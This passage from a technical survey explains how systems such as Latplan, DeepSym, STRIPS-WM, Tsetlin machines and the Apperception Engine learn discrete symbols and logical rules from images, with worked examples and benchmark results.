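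Suppose *m* turns 0 into −1 and 1 into +1. If *e* is 3 for some bit, the sum is 2 or 4, so the bit always becomes 1 and belongs on the add list. If *e* is −3, the sum is −4 or −2, so the bit always becomes 0 and belongs on the delete list. If *e* is 0.2, the sum is −0.8 or 1.2, so the bit keeps its value. No value of *e* can flip the bit both ways, since −1 + *e* would have to be positive while 1 + *e* was negative. Every action therefore follows the STRIPS rule. The program finds each action's effects by applying it once to a code of all zeros and once to a code of all ones.

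This restriction also influences which bits the network learns, because it learns them together with the actions. Asai and colleagues give the example of a cube whose eight corners each have a three-bit code. If every edge changes exactly one bit, three kinds of change describe all twelve edges, ignoring direction. Shuffling the codes among the corners raises that number to nine. Both assignments identify the corners equally well, but only the first gives a compact STRIPS model.

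In practice, *m* is a standard network layer whose slope occasionally becomes negative, which allows a bit to flip. The program then splits the action into two versions, one for each starting value of the bit. This usually adds little overhead, but the number of versions doubles with every flipping bit. In one model of the warehouse game Sokoban, splitting turned 1,115 actions into 47,451.

Preconditions need a separate method. A forward-only version of Latplan identifies them as the bits that had the same value every time an action occurred, which misses conditions that involve several bits at once. A two-way version adds a backward copy of Back-to-Logit, which predicts the earlier code from the later one. The effects of the reversed action are used as the preconditions of the original.

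### An 8-puzzle from picture to plan

In the 8-puzzle, the player slides tiles around a three-by-three board with one empty cell. Asai and colleagues drew the tiles with handwritten digits, used 0 for the empty cell, and made each picture 42 by 42 pixels. The puzzle has 362,880 arrangements and 967,680 possible moves. Latplan received 5,000 pairs of images, about half a percent of the moves, and a tenth of those went to tuning and testing. Solving a problem then takes five steps:

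1. The user supplies a picture of the scrambled board and a picture of the board in order.
2. The encoder turns each picture into a code of 300 bits. In the final model, only 225 of them ever changed from one picture to another.
3. The program writes a PDDL problem file. The bits of the first code describe the initial state, and the goal specifies the value of every bit in the second. The domain file already contains 1,665 learned actions.
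4. Fast Downward, a widely used planner, searches for a sequence of actions that turns the first code into the second.
5. The program applies the actions one at a time, and the decoder draws a picture of each resulting code.

In one published example, the result is a strip of pictures showing a 14-move solution, the shortest possible. The plan has to be shown as pictures because its bits and actions have no names that a person could understand. A hand-written model could use 81 atoms, one for each digit in each cell, and 192 specific slides. Latplan's file is written in the same language as that model but uses a different vocabulary.

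The planner guarantees only that its plan works in the PDDL model. In another published example, the second picture of the plan shows a board with two sixes. The plan followed the learned rules correctly, but those rules led to a state that does not exist.

### Results in six domains

Besides the 8-puzzle, Asai and colleagues tested Sokoban, a 15-puzzle cut from a photograph of a mandrill, and Blocksworld with computer-rendered pictures of four cylinders. They also tested LightsOut, in which pressing a light on a five-by-five grid switches it and its neighbours, and a version of it with swirled pictures. Each row of the table below covers 40 problems, with a limit of ten minutes each. A separate program for each domain checked whether the pictures showed legal states and moves.

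| Domain | Pixels | Image pairs | Forward-only: valid plans | Two-way: plans found | Two-way: valid | Two-way: shortest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle, usual goal | 42×42 | 5,000 | 39 | 40 | 39 | 6 |
| 8-puzzle, random goals | 42×42 | 5,000 | 39 | 36 | 33 | 11 |
| Mandrill 15-puzzle | 56×56 | 20,000 | 40 | 40 | 32 | 32 |
| LightsOut | 45×45 | 5,000 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Swirled LightsOut | 45×45 | 5,000 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
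| Blocksworld | 30×45 | 20,000 | 1 | 34 | 33 | not measured |
| Sokoban | 28×28 | 20,000 | 14 | 40 | 39 | 38 |
| Total | | | 213 | 270 | 256 | 167 |

The two-way version solved 91% of the problems, and 95% of the plans it found were valid. Learning preconditions backward accounted for most of the improvement in Blocksworld and Sokoban, but the two-way version did worse on the mandrill puzzle, where eight plans were invalid. The method can also handle LightsOut, which suits STRIPS poorly because STRIPS can't express "flip this light". Even a model with one bit per light needs 512 actions to cover every pattern around every button, and Latplan learned 941.

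These scores are a best case. Asai and colleagues trained 30 configurations for each domain and reported the one that produced the most valid plans on these same problems. Blocksworld has only 15,000 arrangements and this Sokoban level 23,363, while the learner received 40,000 images of each, so it had probably seen many of the test states. Asai and colleagues reply that the learner still had to generalize to transitions it hadn't seen.

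The results in the table use *merge-and-shrink*, a heuristic that estimates the distance to the goal from a simplified version of the problem. It reduced search time about tenfold compared with an unguided search. Researchers developed such heuristics for files written by people, so this speedup was not guaranteed. Another heuristic, LM-cut, also reduced the number of states visited, but it took so long per state that it solved fewer problems than the unguided search, 213 compared with 247.

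Latplan failed at Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. With four disks and four pegs, it produced no valid plan for any of the 20 problems, even though there are only 256 states. With three disks and nine pegs, it solved 12 of 20. Asai and colleagues suspect that some visual features were too rare, since the smallest disk is in the top row in only 4 of the 256 states. They also mention the small dataset and the shape of the images as possible causes. Drawing the disks differently didn't help.

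### Why the bits are unstable

The encoder usually has more bits than it needs. The decoder gives the spare bits almost no weight, so their scores can stay near zero without hurting the reconstruction. A little camera noise can then flip these bits. The reconstructed image looks just as good, so the reconstruction error doesn't reveal the problem.

A planner, however, treats every code as a different state. If ten spare bits flip freely, a single board has 1,024 possible codes, and the planner may explore the same board many times. It can also fail to find a plan that exists, because the picture of the goal might produce one code while every available path leads to another code for the same board.

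Removing the random noise after training ensures that identical pictures get identical codes, but slightly different pictures of one scene can still get different codes. Asai and colleagues traced part of the remaining trouble to a penalty in the standard training method. If *q* is the probability that a bit is 1, and ε is a default probability chosen in advance, the penalty is

$$q\log\frac{q}{\varepsilon}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-\varepsilon}$$

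The usual default probability is 0.5, so a spare bit can avoid the penalty entirely by staying at 0.5, which makes its value random. Asai and colleagues changed the default to 0.1. A probability of 0.5 then incurs a penalty of 0.51, and the penalty is smallest at a probability of 0.1, which corresponds to a score of −2.2. Spare bits therefore settle safely on the zero side of the threshold. The result resembles the STRIPS convention that any atom missing from a state is false.

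The new default made the codes vary less under noise, and the planner less often ran out of states to search. The new default had a smaller effect on the number of problems solved. The two-way version with merge-and-shrink solved 256 problems with the new default and 248 with the old one. When the start and goal pictures were noisy, it solved 238 with the new default and 236 with the old one. The forward-only version improved more, from 188 to 213 on clean pictures.

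Even with a stable code, Latplan needs retraining from scratch to handle an added block, because its facts don't refer to objects. Asai and colleagues also expect it to fail on digits that are rotated or written in a very different style.

### DeepSym: bits that predict effects

*DeepSym* (Ahmetoglu, Seker and colleagues, 2020) trained a network to predict the effects of actions, whereas an autoencoder has to preserve whatever is visible, whether or not it matters for action. A simulated robot arm poked balls, cubes, cylinders and cups from three directions and recorded how far each object moved and the force on the arm. The encoder compressed a depth image of the object into two bits, and the decoder predicted the effect from these bits and the chosen action.

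The four possible codes matched how the objects behave. Balls, cups and cylinders lying on their side each received their own code, while cubes and upright cylinders shared one because they respond to poking the same way. When Ahmetoglu and colleagues trained a two-bit autoencoder on the same images, it put most objects of every kind into overlapping categories. After the robot practised stacking, a second network learned another bit, which roughly indicated whether a cup was larger than the object above it.

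A decision tree then learned to predict the effect of stacking from two bits for each object and one for their relation. It was 94.8% accurate, and each path to one of its 24 leaves became a rule in PPDDL, a probabilistic planning language. For example, a ball placed on a cup no larger than itself stays on top with probability 0.959. Asai and colleagues had found that tree-based translations of Latplan's network became unmanageable. DeepSym's tree probably avoided this because it had only five input bits.

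Ahmetoglu and colleagues compared these bits with a continuous code that a clustering program divided into four groups after training. On 20 tower-building problems, DeepSym produced a workable plan 95% of the time and built the tower 70% of the time, compared with 25% and 15% for the clustered code. Learning discrete categories during training worked better here than imposing them afterwards. Ahmetoglu and colleagues added predicates by hand to keep track of the tower's height, so the system wasn't fully automatic.

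The 8-puzzle exposed the drawback of predicting single effects. A slide changes only the empty cell and one of its neighbours, so the network could predict the effect without encoding the other tiles. DeepSym's plans moved the empty cell to the right place about 90% of the time but didn't control where the other tiles ended up. The decision tree couldn't recover information missing from the bits. An autoencoder of the same size led to no plans, but this was hardly a fair test, because both networks had 13 bits, which can distinguish only 8,192 of the puzzle's 362,880 arrangements.

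### Letting a solver choose the bits

In *STRIPS-WM* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2026), a network computes a latent code for each image, rounds every number in the code to one of five levels, and learns to predict the next image's code instead of redrawing the image. Training computes the gradients as if the rounding step weren't there, so the encoder can still learn. Each code becomes a node in a graph, with arrows for the recorded actions. A logic solver then finds the bits and the STRIPS rules together, and a second network learns to read those bits from images. Unlike Latplan, the system receives a number identifying the action for each pair of images.

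The solver must find rules that make every recorded action possible in the state where it occurred. It penalizes each failure to reproduce a recorded result, and each action the rules allow in a state where nobody recorded it, although some of these actions might be possible. Among equally good solutions, it selects those with the fewest effects, and then those with the fewest preconditions.

When unrecorded actions were not ruled out, the solver found a two-state model that explained every recorded transition, and the success rate fell to zero. Perfect agreement with the recorded transitions is therefore weak evidence that a learner has found useful symbols.

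In a small world of blocks with 16 states, STRIPS-WM found nine bits and solved every test problem. With real photographs of objects on a dinner table, the network produced 111 codes for 71 states, so some arrangements had more than one code. The solver merged the codes into exactly 71 states. Planning with the merged states had a 100% success rate, compared with 93.5% for a search that used the 111 codes directly.

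Ajith and Chamzas also compared the system with Latplan. The best Latplan model represented the 16 block states with only 13 codes and solved 67 of 600 problems. When the solver learned new rules for the same 13 codes, the number solved rose to 113. Most of the failures remained because no rule learner can separate two states that share a code. The comparison used an older, forward-only Latplan that Ajith and Chamzas had adapted to accept action numbers, so it provides little evidence about the two-way version.

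The perfect scores apply only to the recorded part of each world. For one simulated dinner table, four actions would have been enough, but the shortest recorded route took 20 because the shorter route passed through an arrangement that never appeared in the data. The bits are still unnamed, and the rules don't carry over to new objects.

*Lifted* rules, which contain variables instead of particular objects, would address this last problem. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (2026) describes a network that learns such rules, in a form people can read, from sequences of images without action labels. The paper criticizes Latplan's models as impossible to interpret. According to Ajith and Chamzas, an earlier system by Xi and colleagues for learning lifted rules from images started with the names of the predicates and actions. That kind of readability comes from the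 people who supply the vocabulary, whereas Latplan and STRIPS-WM have to create their own.

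## Logical rules learned from pixels without gradients

Latplan had to soften its bits during training because gradient descent can't learn through a rounding step. A *Tsetlin machine* works with zeros and ones throughout and computes no gradients. It builds logical rules out of many counters, each of which moves up or down by one after a reward or a penalty. *The Tsetlin Machine* (Granmo, 2018) constructs it from a simple learning device that M. L. Tsetlin developed in the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Unlike Latplan, a Tsetlin machine needs a label for every training picture, such as "this is a 7".

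### Turning pixels into bits

Someone first has to decide how to turn the pixels into bits, and the simplest way is a fixed threshold. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, programmers often set a pixel's bit to 1 if its brightness is above 75. Each image then becomes 784 bits.

A fixed threshold is sensitive to lighting. If a lamp brightens every pixel by 20 levels, all pixels between 56 and 75 change their bit. *Adaptive thresholding* instead compares each pixel with the average of the pixels around it. The lamp raises both by the same amount, so the bits stay the same unless some pixels were already close to the maximum of 255.

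One bit per pixel loses most of the shades of grey. A *thermometer code* keeps more of them by using several thresholds. With thresholds at 32, 64, 96, 128, 160, 192 and 224, a pixel of brightness 149 exceeds the first four, so its code is 1111000. A rule can then pick out a range of brightness with two bits. For example, "brighter than 96 and not brighter than 160" covers the values from 97 to 160. Ordinary binary numbers are much less convenient, because 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000, so two nearly identical greys differ in all eight bits. Researchers have also used thermometer codes to defend neural networks against deliberately altered images.

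### Clauses and votes

A *literal* is an input bit or its negation, so 784 bits give 1,568 literals. A *clause* joins some of these literals with AND, so it is true for a picture only if all of them are true. A clause for the digit 0 might require bright pixels along a curve and dark ones in the middle.

Each class has its own clauses. In the basic version, half vote for the class and half against it. The total vote *v* is the number of true clauses for the class minus the number of true clauses against it, and the machine predicts the class with the highest total. Later versions give each clause a weight.

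Each clause has a counter, called a *Tsetlin automaton*, for every literal. The counter runs from 1 to 2*N*, and the clause includes the literal only if the counter is above *N*. A counter at either end of its range therefore needs many moves in the other direction before the clause changes. With 2,000 clauses for each of the ten digits, an MNIST machine has about 31 million counters.

### Rewards and penalties

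The machine goes through the labelled examples one at a time. For each example, it chooses at random which clauses to update. The probability of updating a clause is

$$\frac{T-v}{2T}\ \text{ if the example belongs to the class,}\qquad \frac{T+v}{2T}\ \text{ if it does not}$$

where *T* is a target that the user sets, and the machine treats votes beyond *T* or −*T* as equal to them. If *T* = 15 and the vote is 5, each clause of the true class has a probability of (15 − 5)/30, or one third. If the example belongs to another class, a vote of 5 is a mistake and the probability rises to two thirds. Once the vote for the true class reaches 15, updates for that example stop, which leaves the other clauses free to learn different patterns.

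For a chosen clause on the "for" side, the counters move as follows:

| Example belongs to the class? | Clause | Literal | Movement of the counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | true | true | up 1 with probability (*s* − 1)/*s* |
| Yes | true | false | down 1 with probability 1/*s* |
| Yes | false | true or false | down 1 with probability 1/*s* |
| No | true | false | up 1, always |
| No | any other case | | none |

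Granmo calls the movements for examples of the class *Type I* feedback and those for other examples *Type II* feedback. Clauses that vote against the class receive Type II feedback for examples of the class and Type I feedback for other examples. The user also sets *s*, and a larger *s* produces longer clauses. With *s* = 3.9, the probability of moving up is 2.9/3.9, or 0.74, and the probability of forgetting is 1/3.9, or 0.26.

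Type I feedback makes a clause describe its class more closely. Type II feedback corrects a false positive by adding literals that would have made the clause false.

### Learning XOR

XOR is true when exactly one of two bits is 1. It is hard for a greedy learner that picks the best single test first, because neither bit predicts the answer on its own.

Suppose each counter runs from 1 to 6, so a clause includes a literal from 4 upwards. A clause that votes for "XOR is true" currently contains only x1. The table shows three updates, with the random moves filled in:

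| Input (x1, x2) | Label | Clause | x1 | NOT x1 | x2 | NOT x2 | Clause afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | x1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | true | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | x1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | true | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | x1 AND NOT x2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | false | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | x1 AND NOT x2 |

On (1, 0), the clause is rightly true. The counters for the true literals, x1 and NOT x2, happen to rise, and the counter for NOT x1 happens to fall. On (1, 1), the clause is wrongly true, so the counters for both false literals, NOT x1 and NOT x2, rise with certainty, and NOT x2 enters the clause. If the counter for NOT x1 had not fallen earlier, NOT x1 would have entered too, and the clause could never be true until forgetting removed one of the contradictory literals.

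On (0, 1), the clause is false although the answer is 1. Each of the four counters then has a 26% chance of falling, and here only the counter for NOT x1 falls. Another clause has to learn this half of XOR.

The same rules can find XOR when many labels are wrong. Let *p* be the share of examples labelled 1 in which the clause and a given literal are both true. If all these examples are equally likely to trigger an update, Type I feedback moves the literal's counter by an average of

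$$p\,\frac{s-1}{s}-(1-p)\,\frac{1}{s}=p-\frac{1}{s}$$

So a literal tends to enter the clause if *p* is above 1/*s*, or 0.256 here. With 40% of the labels flipped, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) each make up 30% of the examples labelled 1, and (1, 1) and (0, 0) each make up 20%. If the clause is x1, *p* is 0.30 for NOT x2 and 0.20 for x2, so NOT x2 tends to enter and x2 tends to stay out. Once the clause is x1 AND NOT x2, an irrelevant random bit has a *p* of 0.15, so it tends to stay out too. By this calculation, *s* must lie between about 3.3 and 5 to separate right patterns from wrong ones.

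In *torchtsetlin*, Thambawita, Halvorsen and Granmo (2026) compared six Tsetlin machine libraries, including a new one of their own. All six received the same bits and used previously published settings. In the XOR test, 40% of the training labels were wrong and ten of the twelve input bits were irrelevant. Five libraries reached 100% accuracy, and the new library could print the rules it found: *IF x0 AND NOT x1 THEN 1* and *IF x1 AND NOT x0 THEN 1*.

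The sixth library, Green Tsetlin, ended at 54.94%, barely better than guessing. Granmo had argued that learning has no local optima and finds the best formula with probability close to one. Unlike the other libraries, Green Tsetlin starts its counters at random and shares clauses between classes, so its failure doesn't directly contradict his argument. But it means that users can't rely on the argument for every version of the method.

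### Looking at patches

A clause over a whole image has to learn the same shape again for every position. *The Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (Granmo, Glimsdal and colleagues, 2019) therefore applies each clause to small patches, much as a convolutional neural network slides a filter across an image. With patches of 10 by 10 pixels, an MNIST image has 19 × 19 = 361 overlapping patches. The clause is true for the image if it is true for at least one patch. During training, the program picks one matching patch at random and updates the counters as before.

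Each patch also includes its coordinates in thermometer code, so a clause can require a shape to appear in a particular region. For example, one learned clause for the digit 0 describes part of the curve at the upper right and can match only there.

Granmo and colleagues tested this on an image version of XOR with 40% wrong labels. Each image has 4 by 4 black or white pixels. A diagonal line in the upper right corner means class 1, a horizontal or vertical line there means class 0, and all other pixels are random. They also used MNIST, Kuzushiji-MNIST (cursive Japanese characters) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes), with one bit per pixel and 8,000 clauses per class. The table gives test accuracy in percent:

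| Model | XOR images | MNIST | Kuzushiji-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsetlin machine | 99.12 | 98.57 | 92.03 | 90.09 |
| Convolutional Tsetlin machine | 99.99 | 99.33 | 96.08 | 91.18 |
| Simple convolutional network | 91.05 | 99.06 | 95.12 | 90.7 |
| PreActResNet-18, a deeper network | – | 99.56 | 97.82 | 92.00 |

The rules did best where a short logical rule had generated the labels. On the other three datasets, they also did slightly better than the simple network but worse than the deeper one. Part of that gap may come from using only one bit per pixel. A different rule-based model, the logistic circuit, scored 91.3% on Fashion-MNIST with real-valued input but 87.6% with binary input.

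In the 2026 comparison, the new library reached 99.11% on MNIST and 90.06% on Fashion-MNIST with a quarter as many clauses. It reached 88.29% on IMDb, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, using one bit for each of 5,000 words and word pairs.

The timing of updates can matter as much as the rules for updating the counters. To save time, the new library can collect the counter changes from a batch of examples and apply them together. On the XOR images, its accuracy stayed at about 99.6% with batches of up to 50 examples but fell to 60.5% with batches of 500. The votes stay fixed within a batch, so in a large one too many clauses can receive the same correction before *T* has any effect.

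### Colour images

Photographs are much harder for these machines. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, showing ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Grønningsæter, Smørvik and Granmo (2024), in *An Optimized Toolbox for Advanced Image Processing with Tsetlin Machine Composites*, trained machines on seven hand-designed kinds of bits. With 64,000 clauses and the original training images, the best machine of each kind scored:

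| Source of the bits | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Edges found by the Canny method | 60.6 |
| One automatic threshold per colour | 65.0 |
| Directions of edges in each region | 67.5 |
| Comparison with the average of nearby pixels | 68.4 |
| The same, with nearer pixels counting for more | 70.2 |
| Thermometer code with thresholds adapted to the image | 73.3 |
| Thermometer code with evenly spaced thresholds | 75.4 |

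Adding up the scaled votes of 22 machines raised the accuracy to 82.8%. *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine* (2025) still lists this as the best Tsetlin result, and reports 60–70% for a single convolutional machine, depending on its size. For comparison, Grønningsæter and colleagues cite a vision transformer, a type of neural network, with 632 million parameters and an accuracy above 99%.

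The gap was much smaller on faces. In *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine*, Shende, Granmo and colleagues (2025) used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling". A machine with 25,000 clauses reached an F1 score of 86.56%, compared with 88.07% for ResNet50, a standard deep network. The F1 score penalizes both missed attributes and false alarms. The photographs were aligned, so a mouth was always in about the same place, which probably helped clauses that test for a shape at a particular position. Shende and colleagues also used only seven fairly balanced attributes out of 40, because their machines did poorly when one answer was much more common than the other.

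Shende, Helin and colleagues (2026), in *Loss-Guided Tsetlin Machines*, returned to all 40 attributes with 80,000 clauses. Their new version calculates how much flipping a clause's output would change the prediction error, and updates clauses with a large effect more often. It adjusts the clause weights by gradient, while the counters still choose the literals. The average F1 score rose from 55.2% with the old procedure to 63.9%. Accuracy hardly changed on Fashion-MNIST, from 90.32% to 90.49%, and rose on IMDb from 85.52% to 88.61%. Gradients can therefore improve a Tsetlin machine without changing the form of its rules.

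### The same kind of rule from other learners

Other learners can find rules of this kind without counters. In *Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent*, Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2025) trained their rule classifier, FRR, entirely by gradient descent. FRR first labels each number "low", "medium" or "high", using boundaries fixed in advance. These labels are *fuzzy*, meaning a number can be partly low and partly medium. Each rule has a few slots, and each slot has a weight for every input. In each slot, the rule uses only the input with the largest weight.

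Choosing the largest weight has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate one. The other inputs also contribute at first, and training gradually reduces their influence. One set of learned rules predicts diabetes with the single condition *IF Glucose Level IS High*.

Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues tested eleven classifiers on 40 datasets, all of them tables with at most 85 columns. The average results for the rule and tree learners, and for a neural network, were:

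| Classifier | How it learns | Accuracy (%) | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRL | gradient | 82.33 | 99.9 | 8.4 |
| CART | greedy tree | 80.67 | 39.8 | 5.8 |
| FRR, rules added together | gradient | 78.00 | 32.3 | 1.3 |
| FRR, one rule decides | gradient | 76.90 | 13.8 | 1.9 |
| C4.5 | greedy tree | 76.87 | 131.9 | 8.1 |
| Genetic search | random variation and selection | 70.46 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
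| Neural network | gradient | 82.84 | – | – |

FRR was as accurate as C4.5 with about a tenth as many rules. It was compact because users can limit the number and length of its rules. Gradient descent does not always produce short rule lists, since RRL also uses gradients but needed about a hundred rules.

The cleanest comparison of learners is between FRR and the genetic search, which used the same labels and size limits. Gradient descent was 6.4 percentage points more accurate, so the choice of learner mattered considerably even though the rules had the same form.

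In a check by Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues, a neural network that received only the fuzzy labels "low", "medium" and "high" averaged 83.32%, slightly more than the one that received the original numbers. This gives little support to their suspicion that the labels lowered FRR's accuracy. The labels evidently kept enough information, so FRR probably lost more accuracy because of its short rules or their training.

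Gradient descent can also train networks of logic gates on images. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) study such networks in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*. Every unit is a logic gate with two inputs, and there are 16 such gates, including AND, OR and XOR. During training, each unit computes a weighted average of smooth versions of all 16, and gradient descent adjusts the weights. After training, each unit keeps only the gate with the largest weight.

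On CIFAR-10, making these networks wider soon stopped helping because many of their small circuits became alike. When the width grew from 128 to 512, a measure of how much the circuits differed fell from 3.05 to 1.86. Sending each image to a selected group of circuits restored the variety and improved accuracy. A Tsetlin machine counters the same problem by stopping updates when enough clauses match an example. This may be one reason Grønningsæter and colleagues' thermometer machines continued to improve up to 64,000 clauses, though each of the last few doublings added only about two points.

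### Given bits and learned combinations

There is good reason to doubt that any of these systems learns symbols. *Interpretable rule-based learning in an autonomous thermodynamic network* (Suderman and Rubino, 2026) illustrates a Tsetlin machine with the rule *Has Fur AND NOT Can Fly AND NOT Lays Eggs*, which separates cats from birds. The rule is easy to understand because people supplied the ideas of fur, flying and eggs. With images, people supply conditions such as "pixel 300 is brighter than 75", and the machine learns only how to combine them. People also supply the classes.

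Granmo and colleagues regard the convolutional machine as learning its own feature detectors, which is a reasonable reply for MNIST. A clause that is true for pictures with a certain curve at the upper right is a discrete token that stands for a set of observations, and nobody specified curves in advance. Harnad's "zebra" is also a combination of simpler symbols. People contributed very little to the input here, just a threshold for turning grey into black or white.

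The reply is weaker for CIFAR-10. Accuracy there ranged from 60.6% to 75.4% depending on the kind of bits, although the machines also used different patch sizes. The 22 combined machines scored 79.5% with 2,000 clauses each, or 44,000 in total, while the best single machine had 64,000. Using more kinds of hand-designed bits therefore helped more than learning more rules.

A planner would also have trouble using the clauses. It needs a single atom for "A is on B", but a Tsetlin machine spreads a pattern over many overlapping clauses, each of which can be wrong on its own. Only the total vote is dependable, and its result is a class, such as "smiling", that a person chose beforehand.

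People can read the two XOR rules. Advocates of Tsetlin machines often say this of the rules in general, but the claim is harder to defend for the most accurate MNIST machine, which had 80,000 clauses. Granmo and colleagues printed some that together trace the outline of a 0, but they chose them as illustrations. Cutting the number of clauses per class from 8,000 to 250 lowered MNIST accuracy only from 99.33% to 98.82%, but still left 2,500 rules.

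Another solution, from Shende and colleagues' work on faces, is to turn the clauses back into pictures. For a given photograph, their program places the literals of each matching clause where the clause matched, multiplies them by the clause's weight, and adds everything up. The result shows the pixel patterns that supported the prediction, whereas the usual method for neural networks produces a heat map of important regions. For a whole class, the picture is only approximate, because a convolutional clause can match at many positions. The pictures for "smiling" and "high cheekbones" look much alike, which is useful to know, but adding up thousands of rules hides which conditions have to hold together.

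A rule can be exact even if it is hard to read. A program can check whether two clauses contain the same literals, count how often a clause occurs, or search for every clause that uses a certain pixel. It first has to remove redundant conditions, since "brighter than 64 and brighter than 96" means the same as "brighter than 96". These comparisons are only as useful as the bits that the clauses test, so some systems train a neural network to produce the bits while they learn the rules.

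## Learning the symbols and the rules together

Learning is easier when someone has already supplied either the symbols or the rules, because the learner only has to find the other. A learner that starts with neither has to test guesses about both at once, since badly chosen symbols can make the right rules look wrong. The Apperception Engine learns both together with a logic solver, and Deep Symbolic Learning does so with gradient descent.

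### Theories that explain a sequence

*Making sense of sensory input* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo et al., 2019) describes the Apperception Engine, a program that searches for a logical theory to explain a sequence of sensor readings. In this first version, the readings are already atoms, such as on(a) for "sensor a is on". A theory consists of the atoms that are true at the start, a set of rules, and constraints such as "every sensor is either on or off, never both". Some rules derive new atoms for the same moment, and others for the next moment. As in STRIPS, an atom stays true until something contradicts it. A theory therefore generates an endless sequence of states, and it explains the readings if each reading appears in the state for its moment.

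Suppose sensor a repeats the pattern on, off, on, while sensor b repeats on, on, off. One theory adds a third sensor, c, that nobody has observed:

```
start:  a is on, b is on, c is off,
        b is right of a, c is right of b, a is right of c
rules:  if Y is right of X and X is on,  then Y is on at the next step
        if Y is right of X and X is off, then Y is off at the next step
```

The three sensors form a ring, and each passes its value to its neighbour. This theory has 6 + 3 + 3 = 12 atoms in its starting facts and rules. Evans and colleagues give two other theories that generate the same readings. In one, which has 16 atoms, each sensor cycles through three hidden states. In the other, which has 17, the sensors move around three hidden cells, two black and one white. The engine selects the theory with the fewest atoms, which is the ring.

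A theory must also satisfy four *unity conditions*, which Evans and colleagues based on Kant's account of how the mind combines sensations into a single experience:

1. A chain of relations connects every pair of objects.
2. Every predicate belongs to a constraint, such as the one between "on" and "off".
3. Every state satisfies all the constraints.
4. The rules about change connect each state to the next.

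The engine predicted noticeably worse when Evans and colleagues switched off any one of these conditions.

The conditions don't rule out every empty explanation. If a single sensor alternates between on and off, a theory could account for the readings by treating the sensor as always both. This theory needs no rules, and two invented predicates, one opposed to "on" and the other to "off", are enough to meet the second condition. People therefore have to tell the engine that "on" and "off" exclude each other.

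To find a theory, the program goes through a list of templates, each of which limits the objects, predicates and rules that a theory may use. For each template, a logic solver finds the simplest theory that explains the readings and meets the conditions. When time runs out, the program returns the simplest theory it has found.

Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Apperception Engine*, gave each problem four hours on an ordinary desktop computer. A problem counted as solved only if the engine predicted every hidden reading correctly:

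| Domain | Problems | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cellular automata | 256 | 97.3 |
| Drum rhythms and nursery tunes | 30 | 73.3 |
| Letter sequences from intelligence tests | 30 | 76.7 |
| Combining information from several senses | 20 | 85.0 |
| Objects that are sometimes hidden | 20 | 90.0 |

The cellular automata were rings of 11 cells, each of which switched on or off depending on its own state and its neighbours' states. The engine had to work out from the readings which cells were neighbours. It did start with some information, including templates designed for each domain and the order of the letters in the alphabet.

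It failed on eight rhythms and tunes because the solver ran out of time or memory. For the seven unsolved automata, it found a theory that explained the readings but made a wrong prediction, so the readings and the preference for simple theories were not enough to identify the right one.

### A network inside a logic solver

*Making sense of raw input* (Evans, Bošnjak and colleagues, 2021) extended the engine to pixels by adding a *binary neural network*, whose weights are all 0 or 1. Each unit counts how many of its inputs equal their weights and switches on if at least half do. Logical constraints can express this computation exactly, so the solver can choose the weights and the rules at the same time, without gradients.

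The solver needs a reason not to put every input in the same class, since a world in which nothing changes has a very cheap theory. Evans and colleagues derived a score from Bayes' theorem that provides one. For a single stream of inputs, it is

$$\text{score}=-\text{cost}-\sum_t \log_2 n_t$$

where *n* is the number of different inputs that the network puts in the same class as the input at step *t*.

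Suppose someone writes the sequence *ababab* in bits, using 00 or 01 for *a* and 10 or 11 for *b*. The engine receives only 00, 10, 01, 11, 01, 10. A network that groups these inputs by their first bit gives two classes, p and q, with two inputs each. The theory "start with p, p becomes q, q becomes p" has size 5, so its score is −5 − 6 × 1 = −11. Putting all four inputs in p reduces the size to 1 but lowers the score to −1 − 6 × 2 = −13. The two-class theory scores higher, and its lead grows by one point with each further step. After only four steps, with each input appearing once, both theories would have scored −9.

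In the largest test, the engine had to learn the rules of Sokoban, in which a man pushes blocks around a grid. It received noisy black-and-white images of 20 by 20 pixels, along with the man's moves. Evans and colleagues also gave it the size of the grid squares and the number of kinds of object. For each of ten recorded games, the engine received up to 17 images and then had to accept every correct next image and reject every incorrect one.

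It managed this perfectly for three of the ten games, and one of the three theories was correct for Sokoban maps of any size with any number of blocks. That theory describes what each move does but not when a move is possible, so it omits the rule that one block can't be pushed into another. Evans and colleagues blame most of the failures on games that contained too little information.

For comparison, Evans and colleagues trained two versions of an LSTM, a neural network that reads sequences. Both improved with many more games, but neither became perfect. They argue that small errors matter for planning, because a model that is 99% accurate at each step has only a 37% chance of getting all 100 steps right.

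A second test used strings of bits that didn't mark where one symbol ended and the next began. The engine tried different symbol lengths and numbers of classes. For all six strings, the highest-scoring theory predicted the hidden part correctly. Given a noisy version of *aabbaabb…*, the engine recovered *ppqqppqq…*, the same pattern with different symbol names.

In a third test, an already trained network read sequences of handwritten digits. The engine treated every digit with a probability above 10% as possible, and the theory it found determined which one it chose. In one sequence, the network gave the last image a higher probability of being a 6 than a 1, but the engine chose 1 because no comparably simple theory allowed a 6. The engine could handle a few ambiguous images, but its accuracy fell sharply when ten of the roughly twelve images in a sequence were ambiguous. Ambiguity reduced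 accuracy less for an LSTM trained on one sequence, though the LSTM failed to learn sequences that count upwards. The engine had an advantage on those because Evans and colleagues had given it the order of the numbers.
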